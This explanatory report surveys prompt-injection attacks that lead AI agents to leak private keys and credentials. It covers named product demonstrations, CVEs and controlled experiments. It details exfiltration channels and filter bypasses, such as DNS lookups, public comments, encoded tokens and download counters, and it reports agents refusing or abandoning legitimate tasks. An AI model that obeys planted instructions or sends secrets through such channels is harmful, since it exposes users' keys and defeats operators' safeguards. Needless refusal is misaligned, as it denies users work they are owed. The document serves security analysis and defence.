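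To prevent this, Anthropic stopped Claude's web-reading tool from visiting addresses that the model had composed itself, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, whose attack Willison described in July 2026, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by choosing links. Anthropic has since closed this gap. The method would be slow for many private keys. A typical 2048-bit RSA key file has about 1,700 characters, each needing its own request, although some newer types of key are much shorter.

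Public comments and commits let an attacker collect a key without running a server. An agent that maintains code often has permission to post replies, open pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) and upload commits. If the project is public, anyone can read what the agent posts. The traffic goes to a site the agent needs for its work, so a network filter is unlikely to block it. Deleting the comment doesn't help once someone has copied the key.

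A less obvious way to leak a key is through a DNS lookup. DNS translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. When a program looks up a name that no nearby server has stored, the query goes to a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read any data the agent has put before it in the name. A firewall that blocks web connections may still allow these lookups, because most programs need them. A name can have at most 253 characters, so a long key would have to be split across several lookups.

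Operators often limit an agent to a list of permitted domains. This prevents leaks only if an attacker can't receive data through any of them, and many large services accept data from anyone with an account. By default, Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. Willison reports that security researchers at PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's account key. In another case, an email assistant sent data to an attacker's Google form because its rules allowed images from that Google domain. Operators have to consider what outsiders can do on each permitted site as well as who owns it.

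Requiring a person to approve each outgoing action is not a reliable safeguard, because people approve too much. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, according to the results Willison quotes. Anthropic published the figure to support its automatic alternative, which it says would have blocked 89% of the commands, still letting about one in nine through.

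### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. They correspond to three of the four steps in the table above. He leaves out the remaining step, in which the model obeys, because he assumes nobody can reliably prevent it. He advises people who combine tools themselves never to let all three conditions hold at once.

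An agent that can read a private key meets the first condition even if it handles no other sensitive data. A company might consider its coding agent low-risk because all its code is public, and overlook the key that signs the code. The agent meets the other two conditions in its ordinary work, because it reads bug reports from strangers and uploads its changes to a public site.

Removing any one condition prevents the theft, but each removal has a cost:

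- An agent that reads no untrusted content can't handle bug reports from the public or look things up on the open web.
- An agent that can't communicate externally can't upload its own work. A separate program would have to do so after checking it.
- An agent that can't read the key needs another program to sign for it. It can otherwise work as before.

Willison later wrote that external communication is generally the easiest of the three to cut off. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. The company says injected text can still reach the model and affect its answers. For most private data there is little alternative to restricting communication, because an agent has to read a document to summarise it. But an agent that uses a private key needs only signatures, so an operator can take the key away and still let the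 agent do its job.

Misusing a key requires less than stealing it, because an attacker can get a malicious change signed without extracting any secret. The agent only has to read hostile text and be able to use the key. Blocking every outbound channel except the one for uploading finished work would prevent many thefts but not this attack. David C cites a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent that had opened a stranger's bug report could neither read the signing key nor request signatures.

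### Comparison with ordinary malware

Malware running under the developer's account could steal the same keys, because it can open the same files, read the same environment variables and use the same network connection as the agent. Prompt injection therefore exposes no key that was previously safe from every program on the account. Malware is also more reliable than an injected agent, which may behave differently from run to run or refuse the instructions.

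To use malware, an attacker must trick someone into installing it or find a flaw that lets it run on the victim's machine. Prompt injection needs only text that the agent will read, such as a bug report, which anyone with a free account can file on a public project. The victim may not have to do anything. Kim and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious document in an email led a company's AI system to send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

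Many defences against malware look for unfamiliar programs, but in an injection attack, an agent that the developer installed and trusts reads the key, and it may use the same commands it normally uses. The attacker also needs to know less about the machine than a malware author, who has to write code for each place where a key might be. Injected text can describe the goal and leave the model to find a way, as Antigravity's model did when its file reader failed.

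The objection is stronger for malicious tools. An MCP server that runs on the developer's machine, under the developer's account and without a sandbox, can already read the key file, so it doesn't need a poisoned description to steal the key. Poisoning matters more when the server runs on another company's computer, because the agent then reads the file for the server. An attacker can also use injected text to get malware installed, as with Willison's helper program. Both attacks rely on the account's right to read the key, so moving the key to a separate account or a hardware keystore protects it from both.

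## Demonstrations against real products

Security researchers have used planted text to take credentials from several widely used agents. Two of the attacks on personal computers reportedly obtained private keys. The attacks on build servers obtained bearer secrets, but a private key stored in the same place would have been just as exposed. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to publicise alarming results.

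### OpenClaw: a private key by email

In Pirch and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw disclosed made-up secrets to someone who messaged it directly. Matvey Kukuy, chief executive of the agent-security company Archestra.AI, had tried an indirect attack in January 2026, when the agent was still called Clawdbot. According to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*, he emailed a prompt injection to an inbox connected to the agent and then asked the agent to check the mail, and it disclosed a private key from the computer it was running on. This reportedly took five minutes.

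Kukuy's public evidence is a screenshot, which doesn't support later accounts that describe the loss of a production key. Kukuy played both the attacker and the victim, and Kaspersky, which sells security software, calls the episode a demonstration. Kaspersky doesn't specify what the key was for, which file held it, or whether the agent emailed it or showed it to Kukuy in a chat. The last point matters because a key that appears only in the owner's chat hasn't reached an outsider.

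A separate test makes the email route more plausible. William Peltomäki, a Reddit user, sent himself an email with instructions that made the agent forward messages from the "victim" to the "attacker" without asking for confirmation. Between them, the two tests got the agent to produce a key and to send private data to someone else. An attacker would need both in a single run, which neither test shows, although nothing in the two accounts suggests this would be difficult.

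Kaspersky reports no response from OpenClaw's developers to Kukuy's test. It advises people who want to try the agent to use a spare computer and throwaway messaging accounts. A spare computer limits the damage because it doesn't hold the owner's other keys.

### Google Antigravity: key files and an uninformative approval

Straiker, a company that sells testing and protection for AI agents, published a more detailed demonstration in August 2026. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Antigravity, running on a Mac with access to the user's inbox. The user told the agent to check recent emails and take care of them. One email, posing as a routine company backup, asked for a script that would find and upload all files ending in .key or .pem, both common for key files.

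Antigravity had a defence that worked against the simplest version of this attack. Packing and uploading the files with ordinary commands would have triggered two approval requests. One listed every key file, and the other warned that the action was unsafe and showed the data's destination. But when the agent put both steps into a script, the user received one request that showed only the script's name and location. The user approved it, and the files went to the attacker's server. The agent disclosed the destination in its summary, after the upload.

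The evidence supports the conclusion that the approval window left out what the user needed to know, but not Padilla Soqui's broader conclusion that the agent talked its own user into approving the theft. Cursor's approval window had the same weakness in Invariant Labs' test, where it hid the key the agent was about to send. Padilla Soqui recommends that trusted software, rather than the model, write the descriptions in approval requests. This would help with a short script, but a user can't be expected to find one harmful line in a long one.

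The person who clicked "approve" was presumably a tester who knew about the attack, so the test doesn't show that an ordinary user would have done the same. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that many would.

Straiker says that the attack stole SSH keys, but the email requested a search only for files ending in .key or .pem. By default, ssh-keygen gives private keys names with neither ending, so the search would miss them. It would find the SSH keys that some cloud providers issue as .pem files, along with many private keys for websites and certificates. Some .pem files contain only public certificates, which are harmless to leak. An attacker could easily have asked for the default SSH names as well.

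Straiker found the problem on 23 June and reported it to Google on 13 July. On 31 July, Google classified the report as a duplicate, which normally means someone else had reported the same problem earlier. Google acknowledged the report again on 7 August, after Straiker had shared a draft of its article. Straiker's published timeline doesn't include a fix.

### GitHub Copilot CLI: a production file in 28 seconds

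GitHub Copilot CLI is a coding agent that runs in a developer's terminal. In October 2026, Adversa AI, which sells runtime security for coding agents, showed that a single web page could make it leak a file of credentials. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes the test. The agent was in autopilot mode, so it carried out each step without asking the user. The developer asked it only to read the page.

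The page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find none in the encrypted text. The agent decrypted the instructions and treated them as its own plan. It read .env.prod, a .env file for a project's live systems, and sent the contents to the attacker's server. The contents arrived after 28 seconds, and nothing on the developer's screen showed that a file had left the machine.

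The result depended heavily on the model. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Heaton doesn't say how many attempts there were, so the 50% is only a rough estimate. Copilot CLI can also choose the model automatically, and Adversa points out that developers who use this setting don't see which model is handling the session. They may therefore be safe one day and exposed the next without changing anything.

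Such a file usually holds bearer secrets. Whether the vulnerable model would also have sent a private key is unknown.

GitHub decided not to treat the attack as a vulnerability because, it told the news site The Register, the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had taken a similar position in October 2025, after the security company Tenable reported that a file's name could inject instructions into Copilot Chat. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft replied that the behaviour matched the intended design of workspace trust, a setting that lets users declare a folder safe.

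GitHub's position has some merit. The developer turned on a mode that removes the approval requests, and the agent stayed within its permissions, which let it read the file and contact other servers. GitHub also can't release a patch that makes a model ignore every hostile instruction, so if every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, the list of vulnerabilities would never end.

But the developer asked the agent only to read a page, not to send a production file to a stranger. Developers often give agents unfamiliar pages, and they can't check those pages for encrypted instructions. GitHub itself warns in *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* that an injection can expose tokens and confidential files "without the user's explicit consent".

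GitHub, not the user, decides which models the automatic setting can choose, and two of the models in Adversa's test refused the attack. It could also require approval before an agent in autopilot mode sends data to a new address. Its reason is therefore a fair warning about autopilot but a poor argument that the product has no flaw. Companies can automatically check for the public record and fixed version that a recognised vulnerability normally gets, but GitHub's decision leaves this attack with neither.

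### Comment and Control: three agents on build servers

GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs on build servers. A project can set it to start an agent whenever someone opens a pull request or files an issue, such as a bug report. On a public project, a stranger can do either, and the agent may start work before any maintainer has read what they wrote.

In April 2026, Aonan Guan published an attack on three such agents, developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He named it Comment and Control, after the "command and control" channels criminals use to direct malware. The attacker sends text to the agent and receives the stolen credentials through GitHub, so the attacker doesn't need a server. A later paper lists Guan as working for Wyze Labs, a maker of smart-home devices, so he has less commercial interest in the result than Straiker or Adversa. His account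 is available as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026).

**Claude Code Security Review** is Anthropic's agent for checking pull requests. Its software copied each pull request's title directly into the model's instructions, placed no limits on the agent's tools, and passed all of its environment variables to the commands those tools ran. Guan put an instruction to print those variables in a title, and the agent posted an Anthropic API key and a GitHub access token in a public comment, presented as a security finding. The same output appeared in the job's log, where an attacker could collect it with less risk of being noticed.

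**Gemini CLI Action**, Google's equivalent, reads the titles, descriptions and comments of issues. The attacker filed an issue, then added comments to manipulate the agent further. The agent eventually posted its full Gemini API key in a comment.

**GitHub Copilot Agent** works on issues that a maintainer assigns to it. Guan hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display but the agent reads. The maintainer saw a harmless request and assigned it to the agent, which copied credentials into a file and included the file in a pull request, from which the attacker could download it.

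#### Why filtering the environment failed

The Copilot attack is the most informative of the three because GitHub had added protections outside the model. Copilot's software removed credentials from the environment that the agent's commands inherited, scanned each commit for secrets, and blocked connections to sites that weren't on an approved list.

The first protection removed the credentials only from the command's own environment. The parent process, which started the command, still had them in its environment, and so did a separate MCP server process. Both processes evidently ran under the same account as the command, so the command could read their starting environments, and it found four credentials in the MCP server's. Running the agent's commands under a different account, or in a sandbox that hid the other processes, would have worked better.

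The other two protections failed for simpler reasons. The scanner looked for the characters that GitHub tokens start with, but the agent had encoded the file, so those characters no longer appeared. The network filter had to allow traffic to GitHub because the agent needs to upload its work there.

Google's agent had the same weakness. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Guan co-wrote, describes an attack on it. The agent's instructions warned the model that the issue text was untrusted. The software allowed only a short list of commands, including some for reading and searching files, and gave them a filtered environment. The researchers disguised their request for secrets as a bug report that needed routine diagnostic information. The agent could carry out the request with the permitted commands because they could read the parent process's environment.

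Guan lists any secret in the build server's environment as at risk, including secrets the project added itself. A project that signs its releases automatically may supply its signing key as one of these secrets. If the job that runs the agent also receives the key, the attacker can steal it and sign malicious software in the project's name.

#### Fixes and bounties

All three companies paid Guan's group bounties for reporting security problems, but the amounts were small and the fixes were partial.

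| Agent | Bounty | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the problem 9.4 out of 10 for severity, blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report and made a fix |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | First closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and said it was exploring further restrictions |

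Anthropic said that its agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objects that blocking one command achieves little when others can read the same information. He recommends allowing only the commands an agent needs. The Gemini case shows that even a list of allowed commands can be too broad if any of them can read files anywhere on the machine.

Fendley and colleagues say that Google fixed the flaw they describe. Tenki, a company with its own approach to automated code review, says that Google responded to Comment and Control by adding more warnings to the agent's instructions, without reducing what its tools could do. If so, that fix relies on the model to resist the next attack.

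GitHub first replied that its researchers couldn't reproduce the attack and that it posed no significant risk. Guan then sent GitHub the part of Copilot's code that filtered credentials, to prove that GitHub had intended to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". It paid a bounty for this report but not for the later one about Copilot CLI, which seems inconsistent, because in both cases an agent followed a stranger's hidden text after a user had unknowingly pointed it at that text. GitHub may have treated them differently because Guan had broken through a specific protection, whereas Copilot CLI in autopilot mode had none that clearly applied.

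These attacks work on only some of the projects that use the agents. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs started by a pull request from a fork, which is someone else's copy of the project. Some projects change this so that their agents can review outside contributions. Fendley and colleagues built a tool to look for projects with exploitable settings and identified 4,174 GitHub workflows, or automated job definitions, that an attacker could hijack. The workflows involved 15 widely used add-ons, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

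### Other ways into a build server

An attacker can also plant instructions in the files that tell an agent how to work on a project. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, tested this on real GitHub build servers, using temporary projects they created for the purpose. One of the four authors works for an AI security company. The attacker adds an instruction file to a pull request. The build server downloads the proposed version of the project, and the agent loads the file as guidance from the project's owners before it starts its review, even though the file is part of what it should be reviewing.

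The researchers write that leading models increasingly resist hostile text in pull request descriptions. Putting the text in an instruction file avoids much of that resistance, because models are trained to follow what appear to be the operator's rules.

One of their attacks also targeted a copy of a credential that the defence had missed, as with Copilot's filter. The sandbox and network restrictions blocked three simpler attempts to steal the GitHub access token. But the standard step that downloads a project's code also writes the token, in an easily decoded form, to a configuration file in the project folder, which the agent could read.

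In November 2026, Worty and Madder described a more elaborate attack in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. They combined a prompt injection with a sandbox escape and secrets read from process memory to target the published version of OpenAI's coding agent.

That month GitHub released Agentic Workflows, a more cautious design that gives an agent read-only access by default and uses a separate job with its own permissions to make any changes. This should make it harder for an injected agent to publish what it has read. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that these protections don't cover workflows in which a project gives the agent direct write permission or adds custom jobs.

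### Two flaws with official records

Some weaknesses in agents are ordinary software flaws that a company can fix, and these are listed in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities under a CVE number. Two CVEs from 2026 concern the rules that decide what an agent may do without asking.

#### CVE-2026-54316: a covert channel through download counts

Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages normally needs permission to visit a new site, but Anthropic had approved Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, in advance. The approval covered every page on the site, including those an attacker had created. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which explains how this could leak data even though the agent was only downloading files.

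Hugging Face counts downloads from each repository (a collection of files published by one user). An attacker could create eight repositories and use injected text to make Claude Code download a file from the second and the fifth. Only those two counters would rise, which the attacker could read as 01001000, the standard computer code for the letter H. A filter that checks outgoing data for keys would find nothing, because the letter never appears in the traffic.

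An Ed25519 private key, a common newer type, has only 256 bits. With one repository for each bit, the agent would have to download about 128 of them, because about half the bits are ones. Other people's downloads could distort the counts, though few people would have a reason to visit the attacker's repositories.

The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163. The advisory gives it a medium severity score of 6.5, partly because an attacker must first get hostile text into the agent's context. The advisory includes files and environment variables among the data an attacker could steal, but doesn't report any theft. Anthropic credits the security company Novee with reporting the flaw.

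Copies of Claude Code that update automatically received the fix, but other copies can remain vulnerable for longer. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists a development product that includes version 2.1.138 and marks the fix as deferred.

#### CVE-2026-12537: trusting the attacker's settings

The second flaw affected Gemini CLI and the add-on that runs it on GitHub's build servers. When a person uses Gemini CLI, it loads settings from a project folder only after they mark the folder as trusted. On a build server there is nobody to ask, and earlier versions trusted the folder automatically. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory, explains that this was dangerous when the folder contained a stranger's pull request.

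An attacker could include a file of environment variables in the pull request. According to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), Gemini CLI loaded the file, and a malicious value could make the build server run the attacker's code before the agent's sandbox started. As with prompt injection, a stranger's text reaches an agent's machine and leads to code that can read whatever credentials the job has, but this part of the attack isn't prompt injection because the model doesn't have to obey anything.

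The advisory also covers a second problem, which does involve prompt injection. In the mode that runs commands without asking for approval, Gemini CLI did not enforce detailed limits on which commands the agent could use. Even if a project permitted only a harmless command that prints text, an injected instruction could make the agent run any command.

Google fixed both problems in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and published its advisory on 24 April 2026. The add-on uses the latest version unless a project specifies an older one. Projects can still declare a folder trusted on a build server. Google says to do this when the agent handles only contributions from trusted people, and to follow its security guidance first if the agent handles anything else. A project that skips the guidance could bring back much of the original risk.

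The official record gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 7.8 under an older version of the same scale. The record credits Elad Meged of Novee and Devansh Batham, and the advisory adds Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. An assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation when the record appeared in June.

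### What the demonstrations leave unknown

A successful demonstration proves that an attack works in at least one configuration. The six attacks that obtained credentials from named products required quite different things from the victim.

| Product | What the attacker obtained | Where it was stored | Route in | Route out | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A private key | On the computer, place unspecified | Email | Unspecified | Ask the agent to check the mail |
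| Antigravity | Files ending in .key and .pem | Files | Email | Upload to a server | Ask the agent to handle the mail and approve a script |
| Copilot CLI | A file of production credentials | File | Web page | Transfer to a server | Turn on autopilot and ask the agent to read the page |
| Claude Code Security Review | An API key and an access token | Environment variables | Title of a pull request | Public comment or log | Run the agent on outside contributions with secrets available |
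| Gemini CLI Action | An API key | Environment variables | Issue and comments | Public comment | Run the agent on issues from strangers |
| Copilot Agent | Four credentials | Another process's environment | Hidden text in an issue | Commit | Assign the issue to the agent |

The evidence for the build-server attacks is stronger than for the two attacks that took private keys. The companies concerned examined the build-server attacks and paid for the reports, and in Copilot's case Guan identified the code responsible. The evidence for the OpenClaw attack is one screenshot. Straiker published screenshots of each stage of the Antigravity attack, but Google neither confirmed nor disputed the details in its reply.

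These demonstrations don't establish how often such an attack would succeed. Researchers publish the attempt that worked and seldom say how many failed first. Isbarov and colleagues ran each of their scenarios five times, and on GitHub all five runs gave the same result, but five runs still leave a wide range of possible success rates. An attack that succeeds all five times could have a true success rate as low as about 55%, since at that rate five successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.55^5). By the same reasoning, the true rate could be as high as about 45% if all five attempts fail.

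The same researchers tried 69 combinations of attack and route, of which 14 worked. At least one serious attack succeeded against each of the four companies' agents. This success rate understates how often a real attacker would succeed, because the researchers deliberately included routes that they expected the build server to block, while a real attacker would use the ones that work.

Tests in simulated environments aren't a reliable substitute for tests on real systems. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with those from three established simulators. The best simulator missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked on a real build server, and the other two missed all 14. The simulators had no equivalent of the file in which the real server stores its access token, so an agent that obeyed the attacker found nothing to steal. In other cases, the best simulator predicted a theft that the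 real sandbox prevented. A leak depends on the surrounding machine as much as on the model, so it is hard to apply a result from one setup to another.

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's add-on for Claude Code, and smaller numbers that referred to Google's and OpenAI's add-ons. Together with the 4,174 workflows that Fendley and colleagues considered hijackable, this suggests that vulnerable setups are common enough for an attacker to find. The two figures come from different searches, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the share of projects at risk. Neither figure shows how many of those projects hold a private key that an agent could read, or how many attackers have tried to take one.

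## Controlled experiments on how often agents comply

Five controlled experiments published between May and October 2026 measured attack success rates for coding agents or email assistants. Only one included an attempt to steal a private key.

### An SSH key on a test machine

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied agents that depend on software someone else controls. They built a small to-do list application and asked an agent to find out why one of its tests was failing. The attacker controlled the application's backend, which stores the data and answers requests, and so could choose its error messages, but had no access to the agent's machine, tools or instructions.

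In the SSH test, the error message listed missing test data as the cause of the failure. It included instructions for the agent to supply the data by reading the SSH private key on its own machine and submitting it to a web address. The key was synthetic, and a trial counted as a success only if that exact key reached the researchers' mock server. Describing the step or printing a command didn't count. The agent ran with nobody present to approve or refuse its actions.

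The test covered five models in a simple research agent, with versions of the application in four programming languages. Each combination was run 15 times, and the key reached the server in 294 of the 300 trials. The six exceptions all involved GPT-5.4-mini, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-coder and Codestral-2508 sent the key every time. In a similar test, the models leaked an API key, which is a bearer secret, in 282 of 300 trials, so they protected the private key no better.

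Two commercial agents did somewhat better on the Python version.

| Agent and model | SSH key sent | API key sent |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent the SSH key in all 15 Python trials when it ran in the research agent, so Claude Code's own software or instructions probably prevented some of the thefts. The rate for Claude Code is imprecise, though, because nine successes in 15 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 84%.

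These rates apply to an attacker in a very good position. For three other attacks, including the theft of the API key, Fu and colleagues put the same text in three places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 2.2% of trials when the text was in a project document, 57.8% when it was in a log file, and 97.8% when it came back as an error message. GPT-5.4-mini showed the same pattern, with 8.9%, 35.6% and 93.3%. An agent fixing software has to act on error messages, so it has more reason to follow one than a remark in a document. But to write error messages, an attacker has to control a service that the agent uses, which is much harder than filing a bug report.

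Both commercial agents, Codex and Claude Code, completely resisted some of the other attacks. One attack told the agent to add the attacker's public key to the list a server accepts, which would let the attacker log in without stealing anything. Neither agent complied in any of 15 trials. When the researchers reworded the request but kept the action the same, Codex complied in a third of trials and Claude Code in 40%, so the earlier refusals must have depended partly on the wording.

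The researchers also tried adding defences to the agent's standing instructions. A general warning that error messages might contain unsafe instructions had almost no effect on the SSH test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still sent the key in every trial, and GPT-5.4-mini in 14 of 15. An explicit policy that banned reading secrets and sending out local information stopped the theft in every trial with both models, but it also blocked legitimate work. Across the study's ten attacks, the researchers paired each malicious request with a similar harmless one. Under the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 60.7% of the harmless requests and GPT-5.4-mini only 20.7%. The researchers also wrote the policy knowing which attacks were coming, an advantage real defenders lack.

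### Poisoned projects and the user's request

The user's request can also affect whether an attack succeeds. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added malicious code to the build or test files of 20 real open-source projects. They then gave Codex with GPT-5.4 ordinary jobs in these projects over 1,920 runs, varying the job, the phrasing of the request and the extra rules supplied to the agent.

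| Job | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and start the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

An agent asked to run the tests usually just runs them, which also runs the malicious code. An agent fixing a bug reads and edits particular files, so it is less likely to run the poisoned one. The agents also seemed to judge the same kind of code differently depending on the task. Across several models, agents that had read the poisoned file warned the user in 35.7% of installation runs but only 11.3% of test runs.

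The phrasing of the request mattered less. Very short, vague requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29% compared with the standard wording. Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations, saying both that a vague request makes the agent explore more and find the poisoned file, and that it makes the agent do less work and never reach the file. Their worked example supports the second explanation, since the agent took 37 steps after a vague request and 52 after the standard one. Adding security rules led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

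The code in this study sent out a standard Linux file rather than a credential. The file lists the machine's user accounts, is readable by every account, and on modern systems contains no passwords. But the code ran with the agent's permissions, so it could have read an unencrypted SSH key just as easily. The model would only have had to run the tests, not decide to disclose the key, so training a model to refuse requests for private keys would do little against this attack.

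### Mixed harmful actions

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically generates attacks and the fake websites and files needed to test them. The resulting benchmark includes 30 standard cases of indirect prompt injection, each confined to a single session. Codex with GPT-5.4 did what the attacker wanted in 7 cases (23.3%), and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 5 (16.7%). A difference of two cases is too small to show that either agent is safer.

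The full benchmark covers nine kinds of harm, from stealing credentials to deleting files and making unauthorised purchases. Li and colleagues don't divide the results for the 30 standard cases by type of harm, so readers can't tell how many of the 12 successes involved a credential. The system selected attacks that had already worked in a trial run, by default against OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the cases aren't a random sample of possible attacks. The two rates are best read as the share of attacks proven on one agent that also work on another. This is useful because a real attacker can test attacks in private in the same way.

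Claude Code also finished only 36.7% of the legitimate tasks in these cases, compared with 70% for Codex. Some of its apparent resistance may come from doing less work, which gives it fewer chances to do something harmful.

In other cases, the attack tried to make the agent save the attacker's instructions in its own configuration file or install a malicious add-on. This worked in 39 of 60 cases (65%) with Codex and 16 of 60 (26.7%) with Claude Code. The agent loads such files again in later sessions, so one success can give the attacker many chances to reach a key.

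### Nine targets in Claude Code

In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who keeps revising the injected text will eventually succeed. They set nine goals for the attack and asked Claude Code to summarise a file that contained the attacker's text. A second model revised the text after each failure.

The attacks achieved all three goals in the mildest category: repeating a given phrase, reading a sensitive file and leaking environment variables. They also achieved two of the three goals that involved a temporary action (calling one of the agent's add-ons and making a network request). They only partly succeeded at the third, running a shell command, and at making lasting changes to files or to the agent's memory.

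The file and environment-variable goals are the closest to stealing a key, because both are common places to keep one. However, Chen and colleagues treated the network request as a separate goal, so success at the first two seems to mean only that the data appeared in the agent's output. A thief would also have to get the data out, and the study doesn't report a run in which both happened.

The result also provides little evidence about Anthropic's models, because the researchers tested Claude Code's software with another company's model, MiniMax-M2.1. They also set the software to approve every action automatically, which turned off one of its main protections.

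### Passwords sent to the wrong recipient

The attacks described so far either tell the agent to do something its user didn't ask for or hide code that does it. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested a different deception, in which the agent does exactly what the user asked but deals with an impostor. For example, the user might ask the agent to sign in to a bank and give it a link to a fake copy of the bank's site. The attack works if the agent fails to notice that the recipient is wrong, so it needs no text telling the agent to ignore its instructions.

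The researchers invented 15 services, from banks to clinics, and gave seven models made-up passwords and personal details for them. Half of the scenarios used an illegitimate destination, and submitting any of the supplied account details to it counted as a leak. When the user asked the agent to sign in, leak rates ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights. When the user asked only for help sorting an inbox, every model leaked less, at rates from 1.8% to about 41%, but the models also ignored more of the genuine requests. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of the inbox scenarios with an illegitimate destination and left 88.3% of the legitimate ones unfinished.

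Checking the destination considerably reduced leaks in the sign-in tests. When the researchers gave the models each service's official address and told them to compare it with the page's address before entering a password, leak rates fell for all seven models.

| Model | Leak rate without guidance | Leak rate with address check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% |
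| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% |

Five of the seven also completed more of the legitimate sign-ins, unlike the models under Fu and colleagues' broad policy. The improvement can't all come from the instruction to check, because the guidance also included the official addresses, which the models without guidance lacked. When the user merely asked the agent to be careful, the tradeoff was worse. Compared with neutral wording, this request cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate by 50.5 percentage points but also cut its completion of legitimate tasks by 46.9 points.

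Many of the remaining leaks occurred in the eighth of illegitimate scenarios where the address was correct but the connection was unencrypted, so someone on the network could have read the password. Most models overlooked this even when told to check the address. These scenarios account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 5's leaks across all the sign-in tests. Ahmed and colleagues are right to count these leaks as unsafe, but an attacker would need to intercept the traffic, which is harder than sending an email with a fake link.

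The study used no private keys. Its central problem hardly arises with them, because logging in with a key never requires sending it. A rule against sending private keys would therefore be simpler to follow than a rule about where passwords may go, and software could enforce it without relying on the model.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The five experiments counted different things as success.

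| Experiment | What the attacker sought | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | A synthetic SSH private key | The exact key reaches a mock server | 60% to 98%, depending on the agent |
| Zhu and colleagues | A list of user accounts | The data reaches a mock server | 8.6% to 45.5%, depending on the job |
| Li and colleagues | Various harmful actions | Files or application records show the intended harm | 16.7% and 23.3% |
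| Chen and colleagues | Nine goals, two of them involving places where keys are kept | At least one version of the text fully achieves the goal | 5 of 9 goals |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Passwords and personal data | Any account detail reaches an illegitimate destination | 19.9% to 76.7% when asked to sign in |

The attacker had hundreds of tries at each of the nine goals, so the result would look very different as a rate per attempt. The SSH test allowed only one trial at a time, but it used a text that the researchers had already prepared for the purpose.

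All the secrets were fake. A model that recognised a key or web address as part of a test might have been more willing to send the key than in real use, or less willing if it suspected that its security was being tested. None of the studies shows which effect is larger. The test machines were simpler than real ones, and in the SSH experiment the mock server was on the local network, so a filter on outside connections would not have stopped the agent from reaching it.

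None of the experiments tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already replaced with newer versions. Their 98% result is good evidence that agents will hand over a private key under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show how often current agents would do so.

### The argument from better models

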